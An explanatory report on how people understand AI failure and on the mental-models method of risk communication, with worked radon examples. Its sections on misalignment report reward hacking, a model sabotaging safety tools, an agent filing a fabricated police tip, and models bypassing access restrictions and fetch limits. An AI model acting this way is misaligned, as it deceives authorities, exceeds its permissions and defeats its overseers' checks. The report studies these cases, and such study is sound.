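# How People Think AI Systems Go Wrong, and How to Find and Correct Their Misconceptions

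## Background: mental models and the ways AI systems go wrong

A mental model is the set of beliefs about how something works that a person uses to predict and explain its behavior. People have mental models of thermostats, vaccines and banks, mostly without noticing, and a rough one is usually good enough. A wrong one matters when someone has to use it to make a decision. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff recall that people thought of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as a lasting contaminant like the waste at a toxic dump, though householders can readily fix the problem. A homeowner who believes the house is permanently contaminated has little reason to test for radon, and a stronger warning about cancer would not change that belief.

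People now form mental models of artificial intelligence too, though it is hard to picture how AI works. Engineers train a modern chatbot instead of writing out the rules it follows. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first until the model predicts human writing well, and then until its answers and actions earn high scores. The second stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Nobody can read the finished numbers and list everything the model will do. Companies also increasingly run these models as agents, which browse websites, fill in forms and operate other software with little supervision, so a mistake can now affect people who have never used a chatbot.

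### How AI systems cause harm

AI misbehavior means any action by an AI system that neither its developers nor its users intended, whatever the cause. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many different causes into failure modes, the recurring ways in which a system, or the people and institutions around it, can break down and risk harm. Li and colleagues prefer failure modes to a list of particular harms because people keep using general-purpose tools in new settings, and someone who understands how a failure happens can reason about a case that nobody has described to them.

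The most familiar cause is error, or lack of skill. Li and colleagues built their survey around 24 short scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot, Waso. In one, a trivia host asks Waso for every African country that starts with K; in another, a cook asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. Leaving out Kenya and suggesting almond flour would both be errors, but the second could put the friend in hospital.

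Biased data is a different problem, because the system may have correctly learned a bad pattern. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its own past decisions, and for twenty years it mostly hired men. The tool will tend to rank women lower. Li and colleagues define biased data broadly, including data that overrepresents one kind of content or wasn't cleaned properly.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a working AI system for a bad purpose. For example, a scammer might use voice-cloning software that works as advertised to impersonate a young man and beg his grandmother for bail money.

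The last of these, misalignment, is the hardest to explain, and most of the argument is about it. It is a mismatch between what a system was trained into pursuing and what its developers wanted, not a lack of skill. The distinction matters in practice because greater capability tends to make an unskilled system safer but can make a misaligned one worse.

Writers do not use "misalignment" consistently. Futurism, a technology news site, defines it as a model doing things that do not align with a user's intentions or values, which would include the almond flour case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines "agentic misalignment" much more narrowly, as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The definition in this report is narrower than Futurism's and broader than Anthropic's.

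One form of misalignment is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a programmer asks an agent to make failing software pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. Anthropic compares this behavior, under the related name "specification gaming", to scientists in a publish-or-perish system who turn out large numbers of weak papers. The comparison is a good one because the scientists don't need bad intentions to respond to what the system rewards.

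Goals can also carry over badly to new situations. For example, a cleaning robot might learn its job in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish. In a family home, it would then find toys, grip them and throw them away. Its skills would still work there, but the goal it learned matched its makers' wishes only in the offices.

The two problems appeared together in a real experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on coding environments from the development of Claude and it learned to cheat on its tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, which dates the research paper to November 2025, the model also began cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. Futurism reports that it told a user that people drink small amounts of bleach "all the time and they're usually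 fine". The comparison with the robot is loose, because this was an experimental model and its behavior looks more like a general habit of bad conduct than the pursuit of a single goal. The experiment does show that training in one narrow area can change behavior in quite different ones.

Members of the public may struggle to tell error from misalignment, and specialists have not settled where one stops and the other starts either. In the summary of a 2026 study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Anthropic asked whether AI systems, when they fail, will systematically pursue goals that nobody intended or take nonsensical actions that further no goal.

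### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows that a single event can be explained in many ways. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on things its models had done on real websites.

In July Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, visited randomly selected web pages, generated example tasks for them and performed those tasks. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides, and at 11:27 p.m. on July 18 the model submitted a tip it had entirely made up. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the text, which offered possible information about the case, described a sighting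 of "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the site gave no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

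Anthropic's rules barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, typing in personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip went into the site's spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, seventy-two days later. The company notified the police on October 7, according to the police account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on October 8, according to Anthropic's own report. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It found no sign that anyone had breached its systems but did not think that settled the matter. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," it said in a statement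 quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages. In one case Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

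### Four explanations of one event

The false tip only partly resembles a conventional bug. A reader used to ordinary software will probably assume that somebody forgot to forbid form submissions, and that adding the rule, or a filter that enforces it, will fix the problem. The instructions did have that gap, and Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case it described. But no component malfunctioned in the usual sense. The model read the page, composed plausible text and operated the form correctly. A rule about forms would also not have prevented the cases involving access tokens or URL shorteners.

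Other people will look for a user to blame. False tips normally come from people, and the sensible response is to trace the sender's account, close it and perhaps prosecute. No such person exists here, because the task came from Anthropic's own test and had nothing to do with murder in particular. People can instead blame the company, as the police roughly did when they told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, drew a similar lesson in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, arguing that the disclosure underlined the need for independent third-party verification. This is a criticism of the developer's care and openness, and it leads to outside inspection and liability rather than to policing customers.

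News coverage can make an AI system's behavior look malicious. A summary above Amy Rosenberg's Philadelphia Inquirer story, reprinted as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), says that the model "posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved homicide". People who pose as witnesses usually mean to deceive, so readers who take the phrase literally may want the model switched off, or even the whole line of development stopped. Others may decide that nobody can control these systems and lose interest. But there is little evidence of malice. No one has identified anything the model gained from the submission, and Anthropic concluded that it was apparently producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic is judging its own product, however, and says its view may change with further analysis.

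The remaining explanation is that the system had been trained to finish tasks. Training rewards completed work, so when the model reaches a tip form, it writes a tip and presses the button. This explanation doesn't require that the model wanted to deceive anyone. Someone who accepts it will want developers to change what training rewards, to count stopping as a success when stopping is right, and to keep agents away from live websites in the meantime. Anthropic is doing some of this. It said publicly that it was modifying its training, and it conceded that, at least for now, such training is not enough without other safeguards.

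Earlier incidents suggest the same conclusion. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found that the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout and never tried to hide what they had done. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm.

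Training to finish tasks is the best of the four explanations on present evidence, but the tip supports it only weakly. Anthropic describes most of the behaviors in its October report as "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Haiku faced no restriction on forms, so it had nothing to work around. Poor judgment about what counts as a harmless example, which is closer to lack of skill, would have produced the same visible behavior.

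These explanations are mental models because people also use them to predict what will happen next. Someone who blames the bug expects the patch to end the trouble, while someone who blames the training expects more trouble on sites that nobody thought to list.

### Fatalism and dismissal

A person can also understand a story like this one correctly and still do nothing about it. Fatalism is the belief that a harm is coming and that no one can change it. Dismissal means setting a risk aside as unreal, irrelevant or too strange to consider.

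A survey needs at least two questions to detect fatalism, because the definition has two parts. The first could be how likely the respondent thinks it is that AI systems will do serious harm on a large scale, and the second how much a determined effort by governments and companies would lower that chance. Respondents who answer "very likely" and "not at all" are fatalists. Those who think new laws would work but that their own vote would make no difference are not fatalists, but they lack the second half of perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can help bring it about.

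Dismissal is harder to detect, because a low estimate of the risk is not enough to show it. Someone who has heard the case, thought about it and settled on one chance in a thousand has a legitimate disagreement with the people raising the alarm. A survey could ask whether respondents agree with statements such as "this is science fiction" or "this has nothing to do with my life", then ask why in an open question. It could also offer a short article on the subject and another on something else, and record which one respondents open.

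Asking people how worried they are would not replace either measure, because a fatalist who has accepted the future and a skeptic who has never thought about it may both answer "not very worried".

Researchers and campaigners disagree about how to respond to the public's apparent misconceptions about AI. Some would find and correct the particular mistakes in people's mental models. Others think the public's general picture of AI has to change first, or that a blunt warning about the worst outcome will do more than an accurate account of its causes. Some doubt that the public is mistaken at all.

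## The case for correcting specific gaps: expert diagrams and open interviews

The most developed method for finding and correcting particular mistakes is the mental models approach, from Carnegie Mellon University. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set it out in a manual, *Risk Communication* (2002), after their group had tried it on radon, climate change, electromagnetic fields, nuclear power sources in space and sexually transmitted diseases. They tell readers to treat the book as "a field guide rather than a cookbook".

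*Our Mental Models Approach* starts from the rule that a message should tell people what they need to know but don't already know, and argues that communicators break this rule remarkably often. Typically an agency asks technical experts what to tell the public, then has its own staff approve the draft, and possibly none of these people know much about the readers. When the readers miss the point, the agency may decide that the public is stupid or hysterical and tell it even less next time.

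What people need to know depends on the decision they face. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes how Jon Merz worked this out for patients considering carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Merz modeled the patient's choice and calculated how much difference learning about each possible side effect would make. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff concludes that doctors should hide nothing, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

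Merz's procedure suits people who start out knowing nothing and need only a few numbers to make a decision. Fischhoff points out that many people instead want to know how the risky process works. They may have to operate a piece of equipment, or want to monitor a local factory or follow a public debate about a technology. Some feel they can judge a danger better by understanding the process than from an esoteric statistic. A voter forming a view on rules for AI agents is usually in the same position, and the mental models approach is meant for such people.

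The scoping review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* gives the book's procedure as five steps:

1. Researchers consult specialists and the scientific literature, and draw an influence diagram of the hazard. This is the expert model.
2. They interview members of the audience to find out what they believe, and compare the answers with the diagram.
3. They survey a larger sample to find out how common the main beliefs are.
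4. They draft a message based on the results.
5. They test the message and revise it.

Later accounts divide the work differently. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) combines the interviews and the survey into one step, for a total of four steps. Kara Morgan (not the M. Granger Morgan of the manual) and Fischhoff make a more important change in their *Issues in Science and Technology* essay by having the team ask audience members about their goals and options before anyone draws a diagram. This looks like an improvement, since a team that picks the decision by itself could draw an accurate diagram of a choice that nobody in the audience faces.

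### Drawing what specialists know

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to summarize decisions made under uncertainty, so that experts and decision makers could discuss them. Oval nodes usually stand for uncertain factors, and rectangular nodes, called decision boxes, stand for choices that somebody can make. An arrow between two nodes means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. In Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's example, an arrow runs from a person's age to severe COVID-19. An arrow into a decision box instead means that the person choosing will know the value of the first node when making the choice.

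A full diagram for radon has many nodes, but eight are enough to show how one works.

| Node | Type | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in the soil under the house | Uncertain factor | Radon level indoors now |
| Radon level indoors now | Uncertain factor | Test result; future radon level |
| Test the house? | Decision | Test result |
| Test result | Uncertain factor | Fix the house? |
| Fix the house? | Decision | Future radon level |
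| Future radon level | Uncertain factor | Lung cancer |
| Smoking | Uncertain factor | Lung cancer |
| Lung cancer | Outcome | None |

Radon comes up from the soil and collects indoors. Householders who test see the result before they decide whether to fix the house, typically with a pipe and a fan that draw the gas from under the floor. The repair lowers the future radon level, which, together with smoking, affects the chance of lung cancer. Current and future levels need separate nodes because an influence diagram cannot contain loops.

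Analysts can give each oval a set of probabilities, such as the chance of lung cancer for every combination of radon level and smoking habit. A computer can then work out which decisions have the best expected result. Fischhoff notes that the diagram is formally related to a decision tree, in which every choice and chance event is a fork. This relation helps keep irrelevant material out, though Fischhoff admits that mental models research does not make full use of it.

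Rough arithmetic shows why some beliefs matter more than others. Suppose a household will fix the house only if a test result is high, which has probability *p*. If they value the health benefit of a repair at *B* and the repair costs *C*, the test is worth *p* × (*B* − *C*) to them, as long as *B* is larger than *C*. With invented figures of 10 percent, $6,000 and $1,500, the test is worth $450, far more than a simple test kit costs. But if they share the misconception that the contamination is permanent, *B* is zero, so they would never pay for a repair and the test is worth nothing to them, however large *p* is.

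On the diagram, this mistake is a missing arrow from "Fix the house?" to the future radon level. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) describes a different mistake. Some people think radon exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, such as the residue from uranium mills, when for most people it comes mainly from gas in the soil. Their first node is wrong, and those who live nowhere near a mine will put *p* close to zero. A leaflet for them would have to explain where the gas comes from, while people who believe the contamination is permanent need to hear that a repair works.

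A radon specialist knows far more than any householder needs. The book's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* therefore has the team first settle which choices the message should inform, then leave out of the diagram anything that has no bearing on them. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) make the same point in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*. A message about cutting emissions and one about protecting a house from floods need different reviews of the science, even though both concern climate change.

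No single expert needs to have the whole expert model in mind. The team reads the literature, drafts a diagram, shows it to specialists from several fields and redraws it. The specialists often have to think about the structure of their subject in a new way. Some of the necessary knowledge may not exist yet. When an outbreak of H5N1 influenza threatened in 2005, infectious disease experts expected vaccines to arrive too late and recommended measures such as more hand washing and face masks. According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, the experts had no evidence on how well people could follow this advice in a pandemic. A useful diagram would have needed nodes that medical specialists could not fill in.

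Lay people sometimes mention factors missing from the expert model. In Kenya, food safety experts wanted to know why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts learned from interviews that shoppers feared the chemicals and didn't want to buy the treated meat. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff would add such a factor to the model and, if necessary, bring in a scientist who understands it.

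The choice of specialists also affects what goes into the diagram. Bostrom cites research by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw greater risks than scientists working as business consultants. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend using formal procedures to choose a panel and giving its members confidentiality so that they can depart from the accepted view in their field. They also consider it ethically imperative to include people with opposing views on contested subjects. The choice matters because the approach treats the expert model as more accurate than the public's. That is a safe assumption about where radon comes from, but AI specialists disagree about much more of their subject.

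A fault tree, an older diagram more familiar to engineers, would have suited radon less well than the group's diagram. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and works backward to the combinations of failures that would produce it. It joins the failures with "and" and "or" gates. For example, the coolant is lost if the main pump *and* the backup pump fail, *or* if a pipe bursts. This works well for finding weak points in a machine whose parts either work or fail. But radon can enter a house without anything breaking, and both the amount of gas and the risk of cancer vary by degrees. A standard fault tree also has no box for a choice, so it would show how the harm comes about but not where the householder could step in.

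### Asking people what they think

In the chapter *Mental Models Interviews*, Morgan and colleagues explain that the team must substantially finish the diagram before the interviews, because it guides the topics the interviewer will cover. The interviewer doesn't reveal what is on the diagram, because the aim is to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as little as possible of anyone else's ideas or vocabulary.

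The solution is to move gradually from broad questions to specific ones. The interviewer opens with a prompt as broad as "tell me about radon", then follows up whatever the person brings up with neutral prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?" until the person has nothing to add. Next, the interviewer asks more directed questions about how people become exposed, what the exposure does to them and how they could control it. The interviewer may finish by asking what the person understands by the experts' terms. In the first radon study, the interviewers used a worksheet to keep track of the topics, and readers can try it on the transcripts in *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews*, an appendix to the book.

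Interviewers have to ask the open question first because a specific one gives information away. If an interviewer asks how a householder can lower the radon level, the householder learns that it can be lowered, and the interviewer can no longer find out whether the householder thought the contamination was permanent.

In one example from Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's own work, interviewers in the early 1990s opened with "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely mentioned energy use, the thing they could most usefully change. They had confused the thinning of the ozone layer with the warming of the planet. A questionnaire that asked whether burning coal contributes to global warming might have produced many correct answers without revealing these gaps.

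The second example concerns smart meters, which electricity companies were installing to record usage over short intervals and charge more at peak hours. When interviewers asked people what they had heard about the meters, people spoke favorably of them. They unrealistically expected the meters to show how much electricity each appliance used and to suggest ways of saving it. If the interviewers had begun with questions that revealed the companies' purpose, they would have corrected this misconception before they could record it.

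The interviewer has to stay encouraging when the person says something false or offensive, and be patient when the person is searching for a word, because any word the interviewer supplies will appear in the transcript as the interviewee's own. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom find that specialists in the subject have particular trouble not teaching, perhaps because they care about it so much, and suggest that experienced interviewers from outside the field may do better. Any teaching can wait until the end. In one of the radon transcripts, the interviewer puts off answering an interviewee's factual question, and teenagers who had answered questions about HIV received the number of the National AIDS Hotline afterward.

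Individual interviews also work better than focus groups for this purpose. A focus group is cheaper per person, but its members tend to hold back beliefs that the others do not share, which may be the ones the researchers are looking for. The evidence is mixed on whether telephone or face-to-face interviews work better. Interviewers stick to the script more closely on the telephone but cannot see when somebody is tired or confused.

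The book adds a picture-sorting task, in which the interviewer hands over a stack of photographs and asks which ones relate to the risk and why. Someone who has run out of things to say about radon may stop at a picture of a supermarket shelf and say that the gas gets into food. People recognize more than they can recall, so sorting can bring out beliefs that an open question would miss. But it can also prompt new ones. The person may never have connected radon with food before seeing the photograph, which is a good reason to show the pictures only after the open questions.

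### How many interviews, and what they cost

Researchers usually stop when new interviews no longer reveal new beliefs, a point they call saturation. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs, provided the interviewees come from varied backgrounds.

Later research on sample sizes broadly supports this figure. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, trace much of that research to a study in Ghana and Nigeria in which 6 to 12 interviews were enough to identify around 90 percent of the themes. They estimate that listing the themes takes at least nine interviews, and understanding the different things people mean by each theme takes about 24. Studies that interview people over the web may need many more, with estimates from 30 to 67.

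With this method, researchers may identify a theme before they learn the different things people mean by it. After nine interviews, they might know that people connect AI misbehavior with "bad programming" but not that some mean a typing error and others mean a programmer with bad intentions.

Saturation can also be false. Wutich and colleagues warn that interviews with little probing soon stop producing new material, so a careless team may conclude that it has heard everything. Even a careful team will miss rare beliefs. If a fraction *f* of the population holds a belief and always mentions it, the chance of hearing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen interviews is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 15 interviews, the chance is over 99 percent for a belief that 30 percent of people hold, but only about 54 percent for one that 5 percent hold. To be 95 percent sure of hearing the rarer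 belief, the team would need 59 interviews. If that belief is dangerous, the usual sample is too small to rely on, because 5 percent of a country is a lot of people.

The main expense is skilled people's time. Doyle, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice*, interviewed 31 people in New Zealand for 60 to 90 minutes each and gave each a $40 supermarket voucher as thanks, $1,240 in total. The team then transcribed about 31 to 47 hours of recordings word for word. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also recommend having at least two people independently code every interview, marking which beliefs appear in it. A hundred or more interviews would give a fair estimate of how common each belief is, but few projects can pay for that many, so the method uses a survey for that estimate.

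### Predicting, drawing and explaining failures

An interview shows what people can put into words, but psychologists also have other ways to study mental models. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) compares about a dozen of them for researchers who want to know whether users understand an AI system.

The quickest way to test someone's mental model is to ask for a prediction. A researcher could describe the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, add that the developer has now banned the model from submitting forms, and ask whether to expect similar trouble on other websites. Someone who thinks the incident was an ordinary bug would probably say no. The answer is easy to score, and the question tests what people use a mental model for, which is predicting what a system will do. But two people may both expect more trouble, one because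 they think training rewards finished tasks and the other because they think the machine is malicious. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking people how confident they are and why they expect that result. They also want researchers to have a clear reason for choosing each case, since a prediction about police forms may reveal little about how someone expects a medical chatbot to behave.

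Drawing shows how people connect their beliefs. Doyle and colleagues asked interviewees where the uncertainty in natural hazards science comes from. People wrote each idea on a sticky note, grouped related notes and drew lines between the groups they saw as connected. People with more scientific training and experience made more organized maps, a difference that a list of beliefs would not have shown. Lay people focused more on control and safety, while scientists concentrated on formal models of risk and likelihood. However, some participants drew no lines at all, and a missing line is hard to interpret because the person may have seen no connection or just not felt like drawing one. Scientists also have more practice with diagrams, which may partly explain why their maps were more organized.

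Asking people to explain or imagine a failure comes closest to the subject of AI misbehavior. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether the person can imagine circumstances in which the software would produce errors or bad decisions. In a related task, people look for mistakes planted in an explanation. These tasks can expose an oversimplified belief that a person has never had to defend. They can also miss it, because people have ready arguments, which Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields", for protecting a simple picture. The tasks may also change what they measure. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it, and explaining it improves their understanding. Researchers who want to know what people thought beforehand should record the first attempt and keep it even if a later one is better.

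People's results on different tasks do not always match. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They conclude that researchers should use more than one task. The second finding is the bigger problem for the mental models approach, because if people can act well on a wrong model, a wrong belief in an interview transcript is not enough to show that anyone will make a bad decision. The team has to trace the belief to a decision before using leaflet space to correct it.

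With all these methods, people may also invent beliefs on the spot. Bostrom cites a survey from the early 1990s in which 39 percent of people in Georgia had never heard of radon. Such a person can still answer a question about how people become exposed to it, perhaps by guessing from the sound of the word, and the transcript will then contain a belief they didn't hold before they were asked. Many people asked why an AI agent would send the police a false tip probably have no existing belief about it either.

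The funnel gives some protection against guesses, because "tell me about radon" lets people answer that they know nothing. Researchers can also note whether each belief came up unprompted or only after a direct question, ask how sure the person is, and repeat the question some weeks later. They should still keep the guesses, because a householder who has never heard of radon and receives a leaflet about it will have to guess at whatever the leaflet leaves out, and will probably guess much as the interviewees did.

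## Comparing beliefs, writing the message and testing it

After transcribing the interviews, the team compares what people said with the expert model, a step called gap analysis. It shows which parts of the diagram people are missing, have wrong or know only vaguely, and which of their beliefs are irrelevant to their decision.

### Coding what people said

Coders match the statements in each transcript to the diagram. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) lists the categories that Bostrom, Fischhoff and Granger Morgan used in a 1992 study of radon. Misconceptions are wrong, peripheral beliefs are correct but not particularly relevant, and "indiscriminate" beliefs are correct but imprecise. Background beliefs and valuations, such as an opinion about who should pay, have their own categories.

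Coders can find missing beliefs only by checking the transcript against each part of the diagram. In interviews about childhood vaccination that Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe, people explained immunity as something a vaccinated person has. They left out herd immunity, the protection a community gains when most of its members have had the vaccine. Nothing they said was false, so a search for errors alone would have missed the gap.

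Coders also add new codes for topics missing from the diagram, especially when an interviewee faces a decision that the experts had not considered. Specialists in the subject then read the transcripts and mark possible misunderstandings.

Two coders will not always agree. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom call 70 percent agreement relatively good for a complex coding scheme, but say that measures of reliability typically correct for agreement expected by chance. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If each coder marks a belief as present in half the interviews, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so 70 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. If each marks it as present in 80 percent of the interviews, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, so 70 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. When coders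 keep confusing two concepts, the team can merge them into a broader one, but it then learns less about what people meant.

Gap analysis also needs a model that experts agree on. For radon this was easy, since a single physicist drew the diagram and other experts agreed with it. Lazo and colleagues found no such consensus on what an ecosystem is. They asked six university ecologists to arrange cards labeled with the main concepts, and kept every concept that appeared in at least three of the six arrangements. The cutoff was arbitrary, but it made little difference here because most concepts fell well above or well below it. On a more divided subject, the same rule could remove a concept that two of the six experts considered essential.

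### Scoring a householder

The codes can also be turned into scores. The invented example below uses the eight-arrow radon diagram from the previous section.

| What the householder says | Code | Arrows covered |
|---|---|---|
| "It seeps up out of the ground into the house." | Correct | Radon in soil → indoor level |
| "You can buy a kit that tells you how much you've got." | Correct | Test the house? → test result; indoor level → test result |
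| "It's bad for you." | Vague | Future level → lung cancer |
| "Once it's in, you never get rid of it." | Wrong | None |
| "It's a noble gas, like neon." | Peripheral | None |
| "The government should pay for the kits." | Valuation | None |

Three simple scores are:

- Completeness = arrows covered ÷ arrows in the diagram = 4 ÷ 8 = 50 percent.
- Accuracy = correct factual statements ÷ all factual statements = 4 ÷ 5 = 80 percent. The vague and peripheral statements count as correct, and the valuation doesn't count at all.
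- Specificity = precise statements ÷ all correct statements that match the diagram = 2 ÷ 3, or about 67 percent.

Another team could reasonably define the scores differently. For example, if vague statements did not count toward completeness, this householder would cover only three of the eight arrows.

Suppose a neighbor says that a kit measures the gas, that a fan lowers a high level, that radon gets in through the chimney, and that it causes stomach cancer. The first two statements cover four arrows, and the last two statements are wrong. The neighbor also scores 50 percent for completeness, but only 50 percent for accuracy. Yet the neighbor knows enough to test the house and fix it, while the first householder, with 80 percent accuracy, sees no point in testing. These scores are useful for comparing groups of people, or the same people before and after they read a leaflet. They are a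 poor guide to what the leaflet should contain, because they give every arrow the same weight.

### Finding out how common each belief is

If 3 of 15 randomly chosen interviewees think radon contamination is permanent, the share of the population who think so could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. In a random sample of 1,000, a result of 20 percent would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The team therefore turns the interviewees' beliefs and the main facts in the expert model into a questionnaire for a larger sample.

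Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true-or-false statements over multiple-choice questions, which are more likely to contain cues to the right answer. But people who repeatedly read a false statement may later remember it as true. Giving them the correct answers before they leave may help.

The questionnaire should also record how sure people are. After each statement, respondents can rate their confidence from 50 percent, a pure guess, to 100 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure that contamination is permanent needs a correction, while someone who correctly says it isn't, but is only 55 percent sure, needs reassurance. A "don't know" option would be quicker, but it encourages people to skip questions on which they hold weak beliefs. Offering "maybe true" and "maybe false" is a compromise, though it records less detail than a percentage.

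The wording needs its own test, in which a few people read the draft aloud and say what they are thinking as they answer. Designers of consumer surveys, for instance, have asked about "prices in general" instead of "inflation". Some respondents took this to mean inflation, but others thought of the prices they paid themselves, perhaps especially gas prices, and their answers varied much more than answers to a direct question about inflation. Plain words can therefore make a question less clear, and replacing "misalignment" with a friendlier term carries the same risk.

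According to Lazo and colleagues, Daniel Read and others extended the climate interviews of the early 1990s into a written questionnaire of this kind to collect a larger, standardized set of answers. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite both 1994 studies, and another from 2010, as evidence that people confuse climate with weather. The mistake evidently lasted, but this tests the mental models approach only if the people in the later study had received a message designed to correct it.

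### Deciding which gaps matter

A team can estimate the value of correcting a belief by multiplying the number of people who hold it by the share of them who would decide differently once corrected. In another invented example, a leaflet goes to 10,000 households, of which 60 percent name the wrong type of cancer and 15 percent think contamination is permanent, according to the survey. If correcting the first belief would change nobody's decision about testing, it would add no tests, even though 6,000 households have the fact wrong. If half of the households that hold the second belief would test once corrected, correcting it would lead to 750 more tests.

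The share of people who would decide differently is hard to measure. Researchers can start by asking people in the same questionnaire what they do, or preferably by getting records of their behavior, and then use regression to see which beliefs go with which behavior. In one study of HIV, a few interviewees had mistaken ideas about how to use condoms. The survey showed that these mistakes were common even among people who otherwise knew a lot, and that people who held them were more likely to have unsafe sex. This is a good reason to make condom instructions the top priority.

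People who take more risks may also have paid less attention to the lesson, so only a trial in which some people receive the correction and others don't can show whether the instructions will change anything.

### Writing the message

Fischhoff says the message should fill gaps, reinforce correct beliefs and correct misconceptions. The invented householder above already knows where radon comes from and that kits exist, so the leaflet can confirm both in a sentence, leave out neon and use the rest of its space for the fan.

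Sometimes people misunderstand the options they are choosing between. When interviewers asked people about capturing carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants and storing it underground, people associated the technology with nuclear waste and said they preferred wind and solar power. But they also had mistaken beliefs about the alternatives, such as that nuclear plants emit carbon dioxide and that solar power is free. Existing leaflets only promoted carbon capture, so the researchers wrote materials that described all the main low-carbon options in the same way. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that readers then showed some willingness to include carbon capture in a mix of technologies. A leaflet that corrected only the beliefs about carbon capture would have left readers comparing it with solar power that they still believed was free.

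Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin warn against the popular "myths vs. facts" layout. They cite research in which readers of such brochures were more likely to remember the myths than readers of brochures with only the facts. In other studies they cite, drawing attention to a falsehood barely changed people's beliefs or even strengthened them. This is a problem for a method meant to find and correct misconceptions, but a message can state the correct belief without repeating the wrong one. For example, telling householders that "a fan can bring the level down" answers those who think the gas is permanent, without giving others that idea.

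They also distinguish between advice that applies to everybody and choices that depend on what each person wants. An order to leave a flood zone may justify persuasion, while a decision about buying flood insurance calls for information that lets people make up their own minds. The team should decide which kind of message it is writing before it tests the draft, because the two succeed in different ways. A message meant to inform people about insurance has still worked if a well-informed reader decides not to buy it.

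Members of the audience then read the draft aloud and suggest changes, and specialists check that the revised text is still accurate. The cycle may run several times.

### The radon brochures

The first finished messages the Carnegie Mellon group tried out were about radon. The group published two papers about its own brochures and an existing official one. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) covers choosing and organizing the content. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) reports tests of three brochures on readers.

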